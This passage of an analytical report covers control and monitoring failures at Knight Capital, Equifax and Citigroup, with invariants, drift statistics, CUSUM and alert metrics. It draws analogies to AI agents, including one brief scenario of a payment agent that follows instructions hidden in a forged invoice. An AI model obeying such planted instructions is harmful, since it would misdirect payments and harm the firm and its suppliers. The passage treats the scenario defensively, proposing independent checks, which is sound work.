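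Knight also had a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price. It didn't apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, and all 212 were of that kind. Even without that gap it would have been a poor defence, because an order repeated thousands of times can be correctly priced each time.

### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for responding to an incident like this. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders began to multiply.

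It was a reasonable guess, because the new code had gone live that morning and removing the latest change is a common first response to a software failure. But on seven of the eight servers, the new code was the only thing keeping Power Peg switched off. Comparing the code's hashes across all eight would have shown within moments that one server differed from the rest. If the staff had then checked which servers were sending the bad orders, they would have found the source of the problem.

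The SEC did not estimate the extra damage in its order. It criticised Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, they could have stopped the trading before diagnosing the fault, and a wrong guess would have lost them only time.

### Checks that need no history

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every case, whatever the market is doing. For a router, the filled quantity may not exceed the ordered quantity. To stop an excess trade before it happens, the software has to include orders that are still open. It should send a child order of n shares only if

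F + O + n ≤ Q,

where Q is the number of shares the customer ordered, F the number already filled and O the number in child orders still awaiting execution.

Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders of 100, close to the average size of Knight's executions. After ten fills, F is 1,000 and O is zero. An eleventh child order would bring the total to 1,100, so the check blocks it. At Knight's average pace of about seven executions a second for each customer order, this would happen after about a second and a half. A cruder check that runs only after each trade would let through one excess trade per order, or about 21,000 unwanted shares across 212 orders, compared with the 397 million shares Knight actually traded.

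The fault would have been harder to detect with a statistical detector than with the invariant, which needs only the two numbers. The first minutes after the open are always busy, and Knight had no record of normal volume for the retail programme's orders because 1 August was the programme's first day.

The check has to be outside the component it checks. Power Peg's own counter enforced the same condition until Knight moved it. An independent check would take Q from the system that receives customers' orders and F from the exchanges' reports, so that an edit to the router couldn't disable it. This comparison of two separately kept records is called reconciliation.

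An invariant can't detect an error in the instruction itself. If a customer types 10,000 instead of 1,000, the router will fill the order as entered and the check will pass. The Citigroup trader's mistaken order that reached European markets in 2022 is an example.

### The same checks for a payment agent and a lender

The nearest equivalent for AI is an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. If it sends payment for an approved $4,200 invoice, gets no confirmation because the bank's server is slow, and tries again twice, the supplier could receive $12,600. A limit of $10,000 per payment would not prevent this, because each payment is below the limit. A rule that the total paid and pending against an invoice may not exceed the approved amount would block the second attempt. The payment software should also refuse any payment whose destination account differs from the one in the approved supplier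 file, in case the agent has followed instructions hidden in a forged invoice.

Neither check depends on how the language model works or why it acted as it did, so both are well suited to agents, which have no narrow baseline of normal behaviour. The approved amounts and account numbers must come from a store that the agent can't edit.

A lender can require that:

- the amount paid out doesn't exceed the amount approved
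- every loan paid out matches exactly one approval
- the income that the credit model used equals the income in the applicant's verified documents
- no loan goes out with a default probability above the ceiling unless the file contains a recorded override.

The third condition would catch the fictional payslip reader's error of turning $5,140 into $4,150, provided the verified figure did not come from the reader. But no invariant can show whether a 14.2% default probability is correct, so the lender still needs drift tests and, eventually, outcomes to check that estimate.

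### The US market access rule

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which dates from 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look wrong in price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the SEC staff's views, explains that these requirements cover every order, whether a person or a program enters it. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the pre-trade controls must be automatic.

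The rule contains no dollar figure. Brokers choose their own thresholds, but they should be prepared to explain why they chose them and how they keep them up to date. This is close to the division of responsibility suggested earlier for AI, in which the supervisor prescribes the mechanism and the firm sets the threshold.

Knight had assessed itself against the rule in 2011 and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight had largely listed its existing controls and tested whether each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An accident in October 2011 could have prompted that question. One of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.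 The 2013 case was the SEC's first under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

### The EU standard, RTS 6

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's standard for algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, is more specific. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle on repeated executions. After a number of repetitions that the firm sets in advance, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

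Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the trading. The firm must reconcile its logs with the exchanges' records, in real time if the exchanges supply the records in real time. It must also have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange.

Knight's case shows why the automatic limits matter more than the alerts. If its unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second. An alert after five seconds would have come when they totalled roughly $12 million. If someone then took two minutes to read it, understand it and disconnect the router, the total would have passed $300 million. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate the loss would have been some $20 million instead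 of $460 million. A hard block, which the user can't override, would have kept the loss much smaller. Cancelling unexecuted orders wouldn't have been enough, because Power Peg would have kept sending new ones. Knight needed the throttle, or something like it, to switch off the router itself.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, addresses a problem almost identical to Knight's. ESMA asks firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders so that a looping algorithm can't exceed the original quantity. It also extends the standard's logic to machine learning. ESMA considers it good practice to test again after changes such as retraining a model, and says firms should watch for small recalibrations that add up to a large untested change.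 A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A bank that rents an AI agent would want the same term in its contract.

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many block a bad order at the firm's own gateway, before it can reach an exchange. In some cases, though, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, so it is unclear who would notice if one stopped working.

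### The cost of stopping a healthy system

An automatic halt can itself do harm, by leaving customers' orders unfilled and the firm with half of a hedge. It can also affect the wider market. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning that other investors rely on them to find someone to trade with. Knight's trading made up about 10% of the volume in US-listed shares, so disconnecting the whole firm by mistake would have disturbed the market. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to plan for the orders and positions left over.

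Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, C the cost of halting a healthy system, and L the loss that a halt prevents if the fault is real. Halting is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L).

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. If a ten-minute halt costs $1 million (an invented figure) and prevents $100 million of losses, the firm should halt even when only one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If an hour's pause costs a lender $20,000 in lost business and an hour of faulty decisions costs it $5,000, an alarm has to be at least 80% likely to be genuine to justify pausing, so it makes more sense to have a person check first.

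Halting a system isn't always safe. If a bank stops the system that screens payments for fraud, it must either hold every payment or let them all through unscreened, and it should decide which before an alarm goes off.

Invariants seldom raise false alarms if the records they compare are complete and up to date, so p in the formula is high. They also identify the particular order, invoice or loan that broke the condition, which keeps C low because the firm can block that one and let the others continue. At Knight, the check would first have blocked individual child orders. Once dozens of customer orders had broken the same condition within a few seconds, the firm would have had enough reason to disconnect the router.

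## Equifax, 2022: wrong credit scores sent to lenders

For about three weeks in 2022 Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus, sold lenders credit scores that were wrong but believable. Knight could have checked its trades against its customers' orders, but there is no similar check for a credit score, because nobody knows in advance that a particular applicant should score 702 rather than 690. The fault was in ordinary code that prepared data for scoring models, and did not involve machine learning. A machine-learning model would have had the same problem, because any model gives plausible answers when its inputs are wrong but plausible.

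### A date that stopped moving

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, is the fullest official account. On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculates credit scores and the "attributes" behind them, such as the age of a person's oldest account. After the change, some scoring models measured time from a fixed date instead of the current date. The Bureau found that Equifax had put "test code" on a live scoring server.

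The order doesn't give the fixed date, so suppose it was 1 January 2022. On 1 April, a person who opened a first account on 1 January 2020 has 27 months of credit history, but the code counts 24, which may lower the score. Another person applied for three credit cards in March. The code looks for applications in the month before 1 January and misses all three, which may raise the score. The same fault can therefore raise some scores and lower others. Attributes of both kinds, length of credit history and recent applications, were among those at risk, according to an unnamed source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

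Developers often freeze the date in their tests so that the same credit file gives the same result every day. A fixed date could have reached the live server this way, though the Bureau doesn't discuss this. It could also explain why testing missed the fault, because a test written for the frozen date would pass.

In August 2022, Equifax (2022) said it had fixed the error on 6 April, but the Bureau says the error lasted until 8 April. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* explains the difference by reporting that Equifax partly fixed the error on 6 April and finished two days later. The error therefore lasted 22 days.

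### How many scores moved

Equifax said in August that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more, but did not say in which direction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, using Equifax's own analysis, counted only the drops and found that more than 600,000 people lost at least 10 points, including 139,000 who lost at least 25. If the two counts cover the same people, up to 160,000 scores rose by 25 points or more, and some of those borrowers may have got better terms than their files justified.

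Far more people had smaller errors. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) puts the number whose scores or attributes differed at all at about four million. Fannie Mae (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, heard from Equifax that the error might have affected about 12% of the scores issued in the period. For mortgages, National Mortgage Professional reported the following breakdown from its source:

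- about 88% of scores didn't change
- less than 9% moved by 10 points or less
- less than 3% moved by 11 to 20 points
- less than 1% moved by more than 20 points.

Some lenders were worse affected. A letter from three members of Congress, published by the U.S. Senate (2022), cites a newspaper report that 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, off by an average of 8 points.

The harm is harder to estimate because a 10-point fall can lead a lender to refuse an applicant who was just above its threshold, but makes no difference to one far above it. The Bureau estimated that lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms, but it gave no figure for refused loans.

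Equifax has since settled several cases. Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) says Equifax agreed in its settlement with New York's attorney general to update its change-control policies, train its developers better and monitor incident reports regularly. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* gives Equifax's estimate that the fault lowered the scores of about 76,000 New Yorkers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports that Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to settle a class action, while still denying liability. A federal court gave that settlement preliminary approval on 17 August.

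### How Equifax found the fault

The most important question here is how long Equifax took to detect the error, and public sources disagree on when it did. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General dates the discovery to March 2022. *Open Letter from Mark Begor* (Begor, 2022), the chief executive's message to customers, dates it to April. If Equifax discovered the error in March, detection took two weeks at most, but the company kept sending wrong scores for at least six days after it knew. If it discovered the error in April, detection took at least 15 days.

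Neither account explains how the fault was found, which could have been through an alert, a lender's query or a code review. The members of Congress asked Equifax how it had determined that there were errors, but the Bureau's 2025 findings don't include an answer. Equifax told resellers that existing controls had contained the problem, according to National Mortgage Professional's source. But Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* mentions additional controls and monitoring to help detect a similar issue, which suggests that the old ones had been too weak.

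Lenders first heard about the wrong scores around 20 May, about six weeks after the fix. By then many of the affected loans had closed, which made it harder to correct past decisions.

### The population stability index

Since no single score looked wrong, a monitor had to look at many scores together. The usual tool is the population stability index introduced earlier, the sum over the score bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e), where a is a band's actual share and e its expected share. The table works out the earlier example, in which five equal bands shift towards the top:

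| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

Each contribution is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Gains in one band therefore can't cancel losses in another.

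*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. The lender does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. The 0.135 in the example therefore calls for an investigation. The 0.2 cut-off mentioned earlier is another such convention.

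Lewis's limits came from an example and take no account of the number of borrowers. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that lenders use the limits without knowing how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 borrowers and ten bands, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials when the population had not changed, and in 55% when it had shifted moderately. With 500 borrowers, the same shift brought the index to 0.25 only three times in 10,000.

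The second comparison is a little unfair to Lewis. The simulated shift had a true index of 0.1, so a larger sample should give a result near 0.1, where the rule requires at most an investigation. The false alarms in small portfolios are a stronger criticism.

The index also doesn't show whether applicants have become more or less risky. If the shares in the table were reversed, with 30% of applicants in the lowest band and 10% in the highest, the result would still be 0.135, although the applicants would be much riskier. Folpmers, a professor of financial risk management, calls this a significant drawback.

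A rough calculation suggests that the index would not have caught the Equifax fault. Suppose each of five bands holds 20% of scores, the middle bands are 40 points wide, and the fault lowers 12% of scores by 10 points each. About a quarter of the affected people in each band, or 3% of the band, are close enough to its lower edge to fall into the band below. The middle bands gain as many people as they lose, so only the end bands change size, with the lowest growing to 20.6% of scores and the highest shrinking to 19.4%. The index is then about 0.0004, less than one two-hundredth of the level at which Lewis would have started an investigation.

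A lower threshold would help only up to a point. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1) / (number of scores), which is also 0.0004 for five bands and 10,000 scores. A bureau that checks a million scores can rule out chance, but ordinary weekly changes in who applies for credit would probably move the index more than the fault did.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a replacement, which they revised in December 2025. It sums (a − e)² / e over the bands and uses a limit that depends on the sample size to test whether any band has moved by more than the lender's chosen tolerance. This deals with the false alarms in small portfolios. But a lender that tolerates moves of five percentage points would have missed a fault that moved its bands by 0.6 points.

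### Adding up small departures

Small changes are easier to detect if they last, because a monitor can add them up. The CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", does this with the formula

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k).

Here x(t) is today's measurement, μ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Each day the monitor adds the amount by which x(t) exceeds μ + k to a running sum S, or subtracts the shortfall. S never goes below zero, so a run of good days can't hide a later fault. The monitor sends an alert when S passes a limit h. A common choice is to set k at half a standard deviation (σ, the typical size of the day-to-day variation) and h at five standard deviations.

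Take a large lender that receives 10,000 applications a day and normally declines 30% of them. Chance alone gives that percentage a standard deviation of about half a point. Now suppose 12% of its scores fall by 8 points, and that 0.5% of all applicants sit at each point just above the threshold. The fault then adds 0.12 × 8 × 0.5%, or about half a percentage point, to the share declined. This is a lasting shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.25 and h = 2.5, ten invented days might look like this:

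| Day | Declined | Amount above 30.25% | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 30.1% | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 31.0% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 30.4% | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 30.7% | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 30.1% | −0.15 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 30.8% | 0.55 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 30.5% | 0.25 | 2.20 |
| 9 | 30.5% | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 30.6% | 0.35 | 2.80 (alert) |

The simpler alternative is a three-sigma chart, which sends an alert when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations above average. The threshold here is 31.5%, and all ten days are well below it.

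This is typical. After a rise of one standard deviation, the three-sigma chart's limit is still two standard deviations above the new average, and a normally distributed measurement exceeds that on only 2.3% of days. The average wait is therefore 1 / 0.0228, or 44 days. The CUSUM gains half a standard deviation a day on average and raises an alarm at five, so it takes about ten days. It also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 930 days compared with one every 740 for the three-sigma chart.

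The Equifax fault lasted 22 days. In that time the chart would have had about a 40% chance of detecting a one-sigma shift, while the CUSUM would usually have detected it within 11 days.

The three-sigma chart is better for big, sudden failures. If the measurement jumps by four standard deviations, the chart detects it in 1.2 days on average and the CUSUM in two. Running both takes almost no extra work, but the lender then gets false alarms from both. These figures assume days are independent and the lender knows its normal average. Mondays differ from Sundays, so the lender should compare each day with the same day of other weeks and estimate σ from its own history. A slow change in the economy will also set off a CUSUM, which doesn't show why declines have risen.

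### Faults that hide in the total

A fault may seriously harm a small group while barely changing the overall figures. Suppose 1% of the same lender's applications, 100 a day, come through one chain of car dealers, and a fault in that connection raises their decline rate from 30% to 60%. The lender's overall rate rises only from 30% to 30.3%, and a three-sigma chart of that rate would take more than 100 days on average to detect the change. The standard deviation of the dealers' daily decline rate is about 4.6 points, so a chart of that rate would show the 30-point jump clearly on the first day.

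A lender can divide its monitoring by product, region, sales channel, credit bureau, model version and server. Divisions by model version and server are especially useful for finding software faults. The Equifax error was confined to one platform, so comparing that platform's scores with those from other systems might have revealed it. Monitoring more segments also produces more false alarms. A lender that watches 1,000 combinations of segment and measurement with three-sigma limits in both directions will get almost three false alerts a day. At four sigma it will get about one every 16 days, and the fault at the car dealers, at 6.5 sigma, would still trigger an alert.

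Input fields need their own monitors because they can reveal a fault sooner than the scores. If a date were frozen on 1 January, the code would make every account look too young, and the error would grow by a day each day. But most people's scores wouldn't change, because a scorecard typically sorts ages into groups and a few weeks seldom move anyone to another group. For the same reason, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing the raw values as well as the grouped ones. It also warns that the average predicted default rate may stay the same if one attribute moves applicants towards a lower risk and another moves them towards a higher one. At Equifax, this could have happened if shorter histories lowered some scores while missing enquiries raised others.

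If the software had recorded the date used in each calculation and checked that it equalled the date of the lender's request, the first wrong calculation would have failed the check. This check needs no statistics and is as simple as the one Knight lacked. But somebody has to think of each such condition beforehand. A lender can write down a few dozen, but there will always be faults that break none of them.

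### Recomputing a sample

Equifax recalculated the scores to find out whom the fault had affected. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis in which Equifax compared the affected scores and attributes with simulated corrected ones. A bureau can run the same comparison every day on a small random sample to detect such faults.

As with sampled chatbot logs, if 12% of scores are wrong, a sample of 24 recomputed scores has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A correct scorecard always gives the same score for the same inputs, so one unexplained mismatch is enough to start an investigation, whereas a statistical monitor has to separate a small shift from ordinary variation. Rare faults need larger samples, about 3,000 scores if one in 1,000 is wrong, but a computer can recalculate that many quickly.

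The second system must not run the same faulty code, or it will repeat the same wrong answer. The last approved version is enough if the fault is new. Catching a fault that has been there for years requires a separately written calculation, which is more expensive. The second system also needs the credit file exactly as it was at the time of the decision, because a payment recorded the next morning could change the score. After an intended change to the model, many scores will differ for good reasons. Engineers should predict those differences before the release and investigate any others.

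A lender that buys scores usually can't rerun the bureau's model, although SR 26-2 applies the same monitoring principles to vendors' models. It can instead compare scores from different bureaus. Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 90 points, and the difference between two bureaus' scores for the same person has a standard deviation of 30. If a fault lowers one bureau's average score by a point, detecting it at three sigma would take about 73,000 applicants using that bureau's scores alone, but about 8,100 using the differences. Lenders that already buy reports from more than one bureau have the data for this.

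A lender can check the payslip reader described earlier by having a second reader process a sample of the same payslips and tracking how often the two disagree about income. Rerunning the first reader isn't enough. If the two readers normally disagree on 2% of payslips and now disagree on 6%, something has changed, and a person can check the payslips to find out which reader is wrong.

### Evidence that arrives before the defaults

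Repayment records would have come far too late to reveal a three-week fault. Before such records exist, a lender can watch how applicants and staff react to its decisions.

Declines are the fastest of these signals, and the lender can learn more from the reasons for them than from their total number. If a frozen date makes credit histories look shorter, more rejection letters will list a short history as the reason, perhaps on the first day. Approved loans matter too, since a wrong score can raise the price of a loan without causing a rejection.

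Complaints are slower and easily lost among others. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If 1% of the 600,000 people who lost 10 points or more had complained during the 22 days, that would have been 6,000 cases among roughly 560,000 others. An increase of about 1% would be hard to notice in the total, but the same cases could be a very large increase in a separate category for unexplained score changes. Many people also had no obvious reason to complain, because the fault didn't change the information in their credit reports, so checking the report wouldn't have revealed it.

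Overrides can reveal wrong scores because the people who make them see the whole file. An underwriter may approve a loan despite a low score if the file shows a 20-year credit history and the score treats it as much shorter. A single override is weak evidence, but a rise in upward overrides across several offices suggests that the scores no longer match the files. This check depends on staff recording their reasons, and when a lender automates nearly all its decisions, there are too few overrides to be useful.

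### A fault or a real change in borrowers

All these monitors also react when the software is working but the borrowers have changed, as they did on a large scale during Covid. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about a third of the UK banks surveyed said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. People who had always had steady jobs were suddenly out of work, and payment holidays let borrowers stop paying without falling into arrears. The models had learned from years in which neither was common. Reinstalling last month's software would not have helped those banks, because their models needed new data or adjustment.

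The best first test is to recompute the scores from the stored inputs, using the last approved version of the software. If the scores differ, the software or its parameters have changed. If they agree, the next step is to compare the inputs with their original sources, such as the bureau's file or the payslips, in case a data feed is corrupting them. If those agree too, the applicants have probably changed, and similar changes at other lenders would support that. Upstart's explanation for its falling approvals in 2025 was hard to accept partly because analysts didn't see the same deterioration elsewhere.

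Some cases fall between an error and a real change in risk. du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks every potential customer's credit for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to each person's record. The data and code are correct, but some people's scores fall although they are no riskier than before. No stability measure can distinguish this from a real change in the population, so somebody has to find out where the enquiries came from.

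The reverse also happens, when applicants look the same but have become riskier. Recent work on detecting drift without outcomes has not solved this problem. The statistic that Potgieter and colleagues revised in 2025 better measures how far the population has moved, but it measures only that, so it would miss a change in risk alone, as Solozobov's monitors did in 2026. A lender therefore needs some outcome data, even if incomplete. Missed first payments show up within a month or two. They only roughly predict eventual defaults, but a rise in them among applicants whose scores haven't changed is evidence that the scores now understate the risk.

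## Citigroup and Starling Bank: limits overridden, alerts filtered out and checks that did not run

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's limits stopped most of it, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. At Starling Bank, a British online bank, the screening software checked customers against only a small fraction of the UK's sanctions list for over five years.

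Both cases are failures of policy enforcement, and neither was caused by machine learning. At Citigroup, a person made the error and a conventional algorithm carried it out. Starling had set up its name-matching software incorrectly. The cases matter for AI because banks put the same kinds of limits, warnings and human approvals around AI decision systems.

### From $58 million to $444 billion

Two UK regulators investigated the trade and fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the bank's systems. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, also covers four years of earlier problems.

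It was a bank holiday in Britain. A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the bank's exposure by selling a basket of European shares. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order management system, PTE. PTE accepts either a value in dollars or a quantity of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so PTE created orders to sell 349 different shares, worth $444 billion in total.

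The trader checked the size in only one field, which multiplied the quantity by a benchmark price. The price feed was down and PTE had substituted a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. Like Equifax's frozen date, the substitute price produced a believable number despite the fault. An error message might have made the trader look again.

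At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override. A second box then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders began to reach CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both boxes.

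| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after trading had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup's controls therefore stopped or suspended about 94% of the value, but the remaining $24.6 billion was more than 400 times what the trader meant to sell. A monthly report that gave only the percentage would make the controls look effective.

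The algorithm limited the damage because it was spreading the sales over the day in line with normal trading volume. Even so, it sold about $100 million of shares a minute, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

### Why the limits let it through

PTE's hard blocks applied to each order separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. In the intended basket, the average order would have been about $166,000, roughly 1/12,000 of the dollar limit.

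The soft blocks were much tighter: $50 million for one order, 30% of a share's average daily volume, and $100 million for the whole basket. A $58 million basket would not have triggered the basket limit, so a warning from that limit would have been informative. The limit did trigger a warning, but the software had no index price and the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the basket's total value. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, this message was at the bottom of the list of 711. PTE could calculate a total, because the confirmation box displayed one moments later. When a limit can't get the data it needs, the software should hold the order until somebody supplies the figure.

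The main gap was the lack of a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA concluded that it would have cancelled the entire order. A hard block at 95% of daily volume would have done the same, and London already had one for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Citigroup added both blocks within two weeks and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. A table showing which controls applied to each desk and order route would have revealed both gaps. A lender that runs one credit model in several countries or sales channels could draw up a similar table.

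Knight's check, which compares the shares sold with the shares ordered, would have missed this error because the order itself was wrong. But Citigroup had another record to compare the order with. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting the client's trade to appear as a positive exposure of $1.075 billion. It showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing fast, so the trader went back to PTE and found the mistake. If the software had linked the basket to the client's trade, a rule that a hedge can't exceed the exposure it offsets would have rejected the $444 billion basket at 08:54.

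### Where the alerts went

At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, the team that monitored orders from the bank's own traders handed its work to another desk because of scheduled leave. The team was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year, and the covering desk normally monitored clients' orders.

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, CitiSmart generated 284 information alerts, each for an incoming order above $25 million. They appeared on the covering desk's monitoring screen, which showed that they all came from one trader. Nobody on the desk escalated them. As prices fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out what was happening.

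A second team monitored for disorderly markets using its own system, which filtered out most of the alerts. The regulators' notices are inconsistent about which type it removed. In its summary, the FCA says the system removed all but eight of the *information* alerts, while the Prudential Regulation Authority says in its summary that it removed 226 of 234 *suspension* alerts, which CitiSmart sends when it halts an order. Each notice uses the other description elsewhere. The numbers fit suspension alerts better, because removing 226 of 234 leaves eight, whereas cutting the 284 information alerts to eight would have meant removing 276.

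The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. The second team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. If someone had phoned the trader and the trader had cancelled the order within two minutes of the first alert, sales would have stopped at about $200 million, assuming an even pace.

The German regulator BaFin also fined Citigroup's local unit €12.975 million for the failure. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) explains that the unit had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it. Citigroup said the matter arose from an individual error, according to a statement quoted in Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*. One person did make the typing error, but it reached the market by passing through limits and alerts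 that the bank had designed.

### Measuring overrides and alert handling

Citigroup's internal auditors had warned in August 2020 that nobody in the region was checking whether overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. That November, another trader clicked through the same type of pop-up, missed a real problem and caused a minor loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

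People learn to dismiss a warning like that. Suppose one basket in 10,000 contains a serious error, and the pop-up appears for all of those and a fifth of ordinary baskets. Then only about one pop-up in 2,000 marks a serious error. If the bank adjusts the limits so that the pop-up appears for 1% of baskets, about one pop-up in 100 does.

The records in the Citigroup case suggest six measures of whether a policy control still works in practice.

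| Measure | How to calculate it | The evidence at Citigroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | Overrides divided by soft blocks, for each user and each rule | Auditors found in 2020 that nobody reviewed overrides |
| Time spent on a warning | Seconds from display to click, alongside the amount of text | At most 40 seconds for 711 warnings and a confirmation |
| Blocks by count and by value | Share of orders stopped, share of value stopped, and value let through | PTE's hard blocks stopped 17% of orders and 56% of the value, and let $196bn through |
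| Limits loosened and never restored | Temporary changes past their review date | One limit tripled in March 2020 and still in force in May 2022 |
| Alerts generated against alerts seen | Alerts from each control, minus those on somebody's screen | 234 generated and eight seen, on the Prudential Regulation Authority's figures |
| Alerts without an owner | Alerts that no named person has accepted within a set time | 284 alerts, none escalated |

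Banks should calculate the override rate by both user and rule. If one underwriter overrides every rule, a manager should talk to that underwriter. If every underwriter overrides the same rule 99 times in 100, the rule is probably set wrongly and its warnings are useless. A very short time on a warning shows that nobody read it, but a long time may only mean that the user was away from the screen. A bank whose staff approve an AI agent's payments should measure both the override rate and the time spent on each warning, because an employee who approves 300 payments in ten minutes isn't reviewing them.

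The limit that tripled belonged to a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff reasonably raised the limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, but nobody reviewed it for over two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, and both regulators concluded that less would have been sold with a 5% limit. If a temporary change has an expiry date, the old limit returns unless someone justifies keeping the new one.

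In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that bank policy required. They didn't know they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so a monitor that counted just the increases would have missed most of the breaches.

Alerts can be lost between the control that raises them and the person who reviews them, so every filter should record how many it removes. Grouping alerts is usually safer than deleting them. A single alert covering 284 oversized orders, worth $189 billion and sent by one trader in six seconds, would have been hard to overlook.

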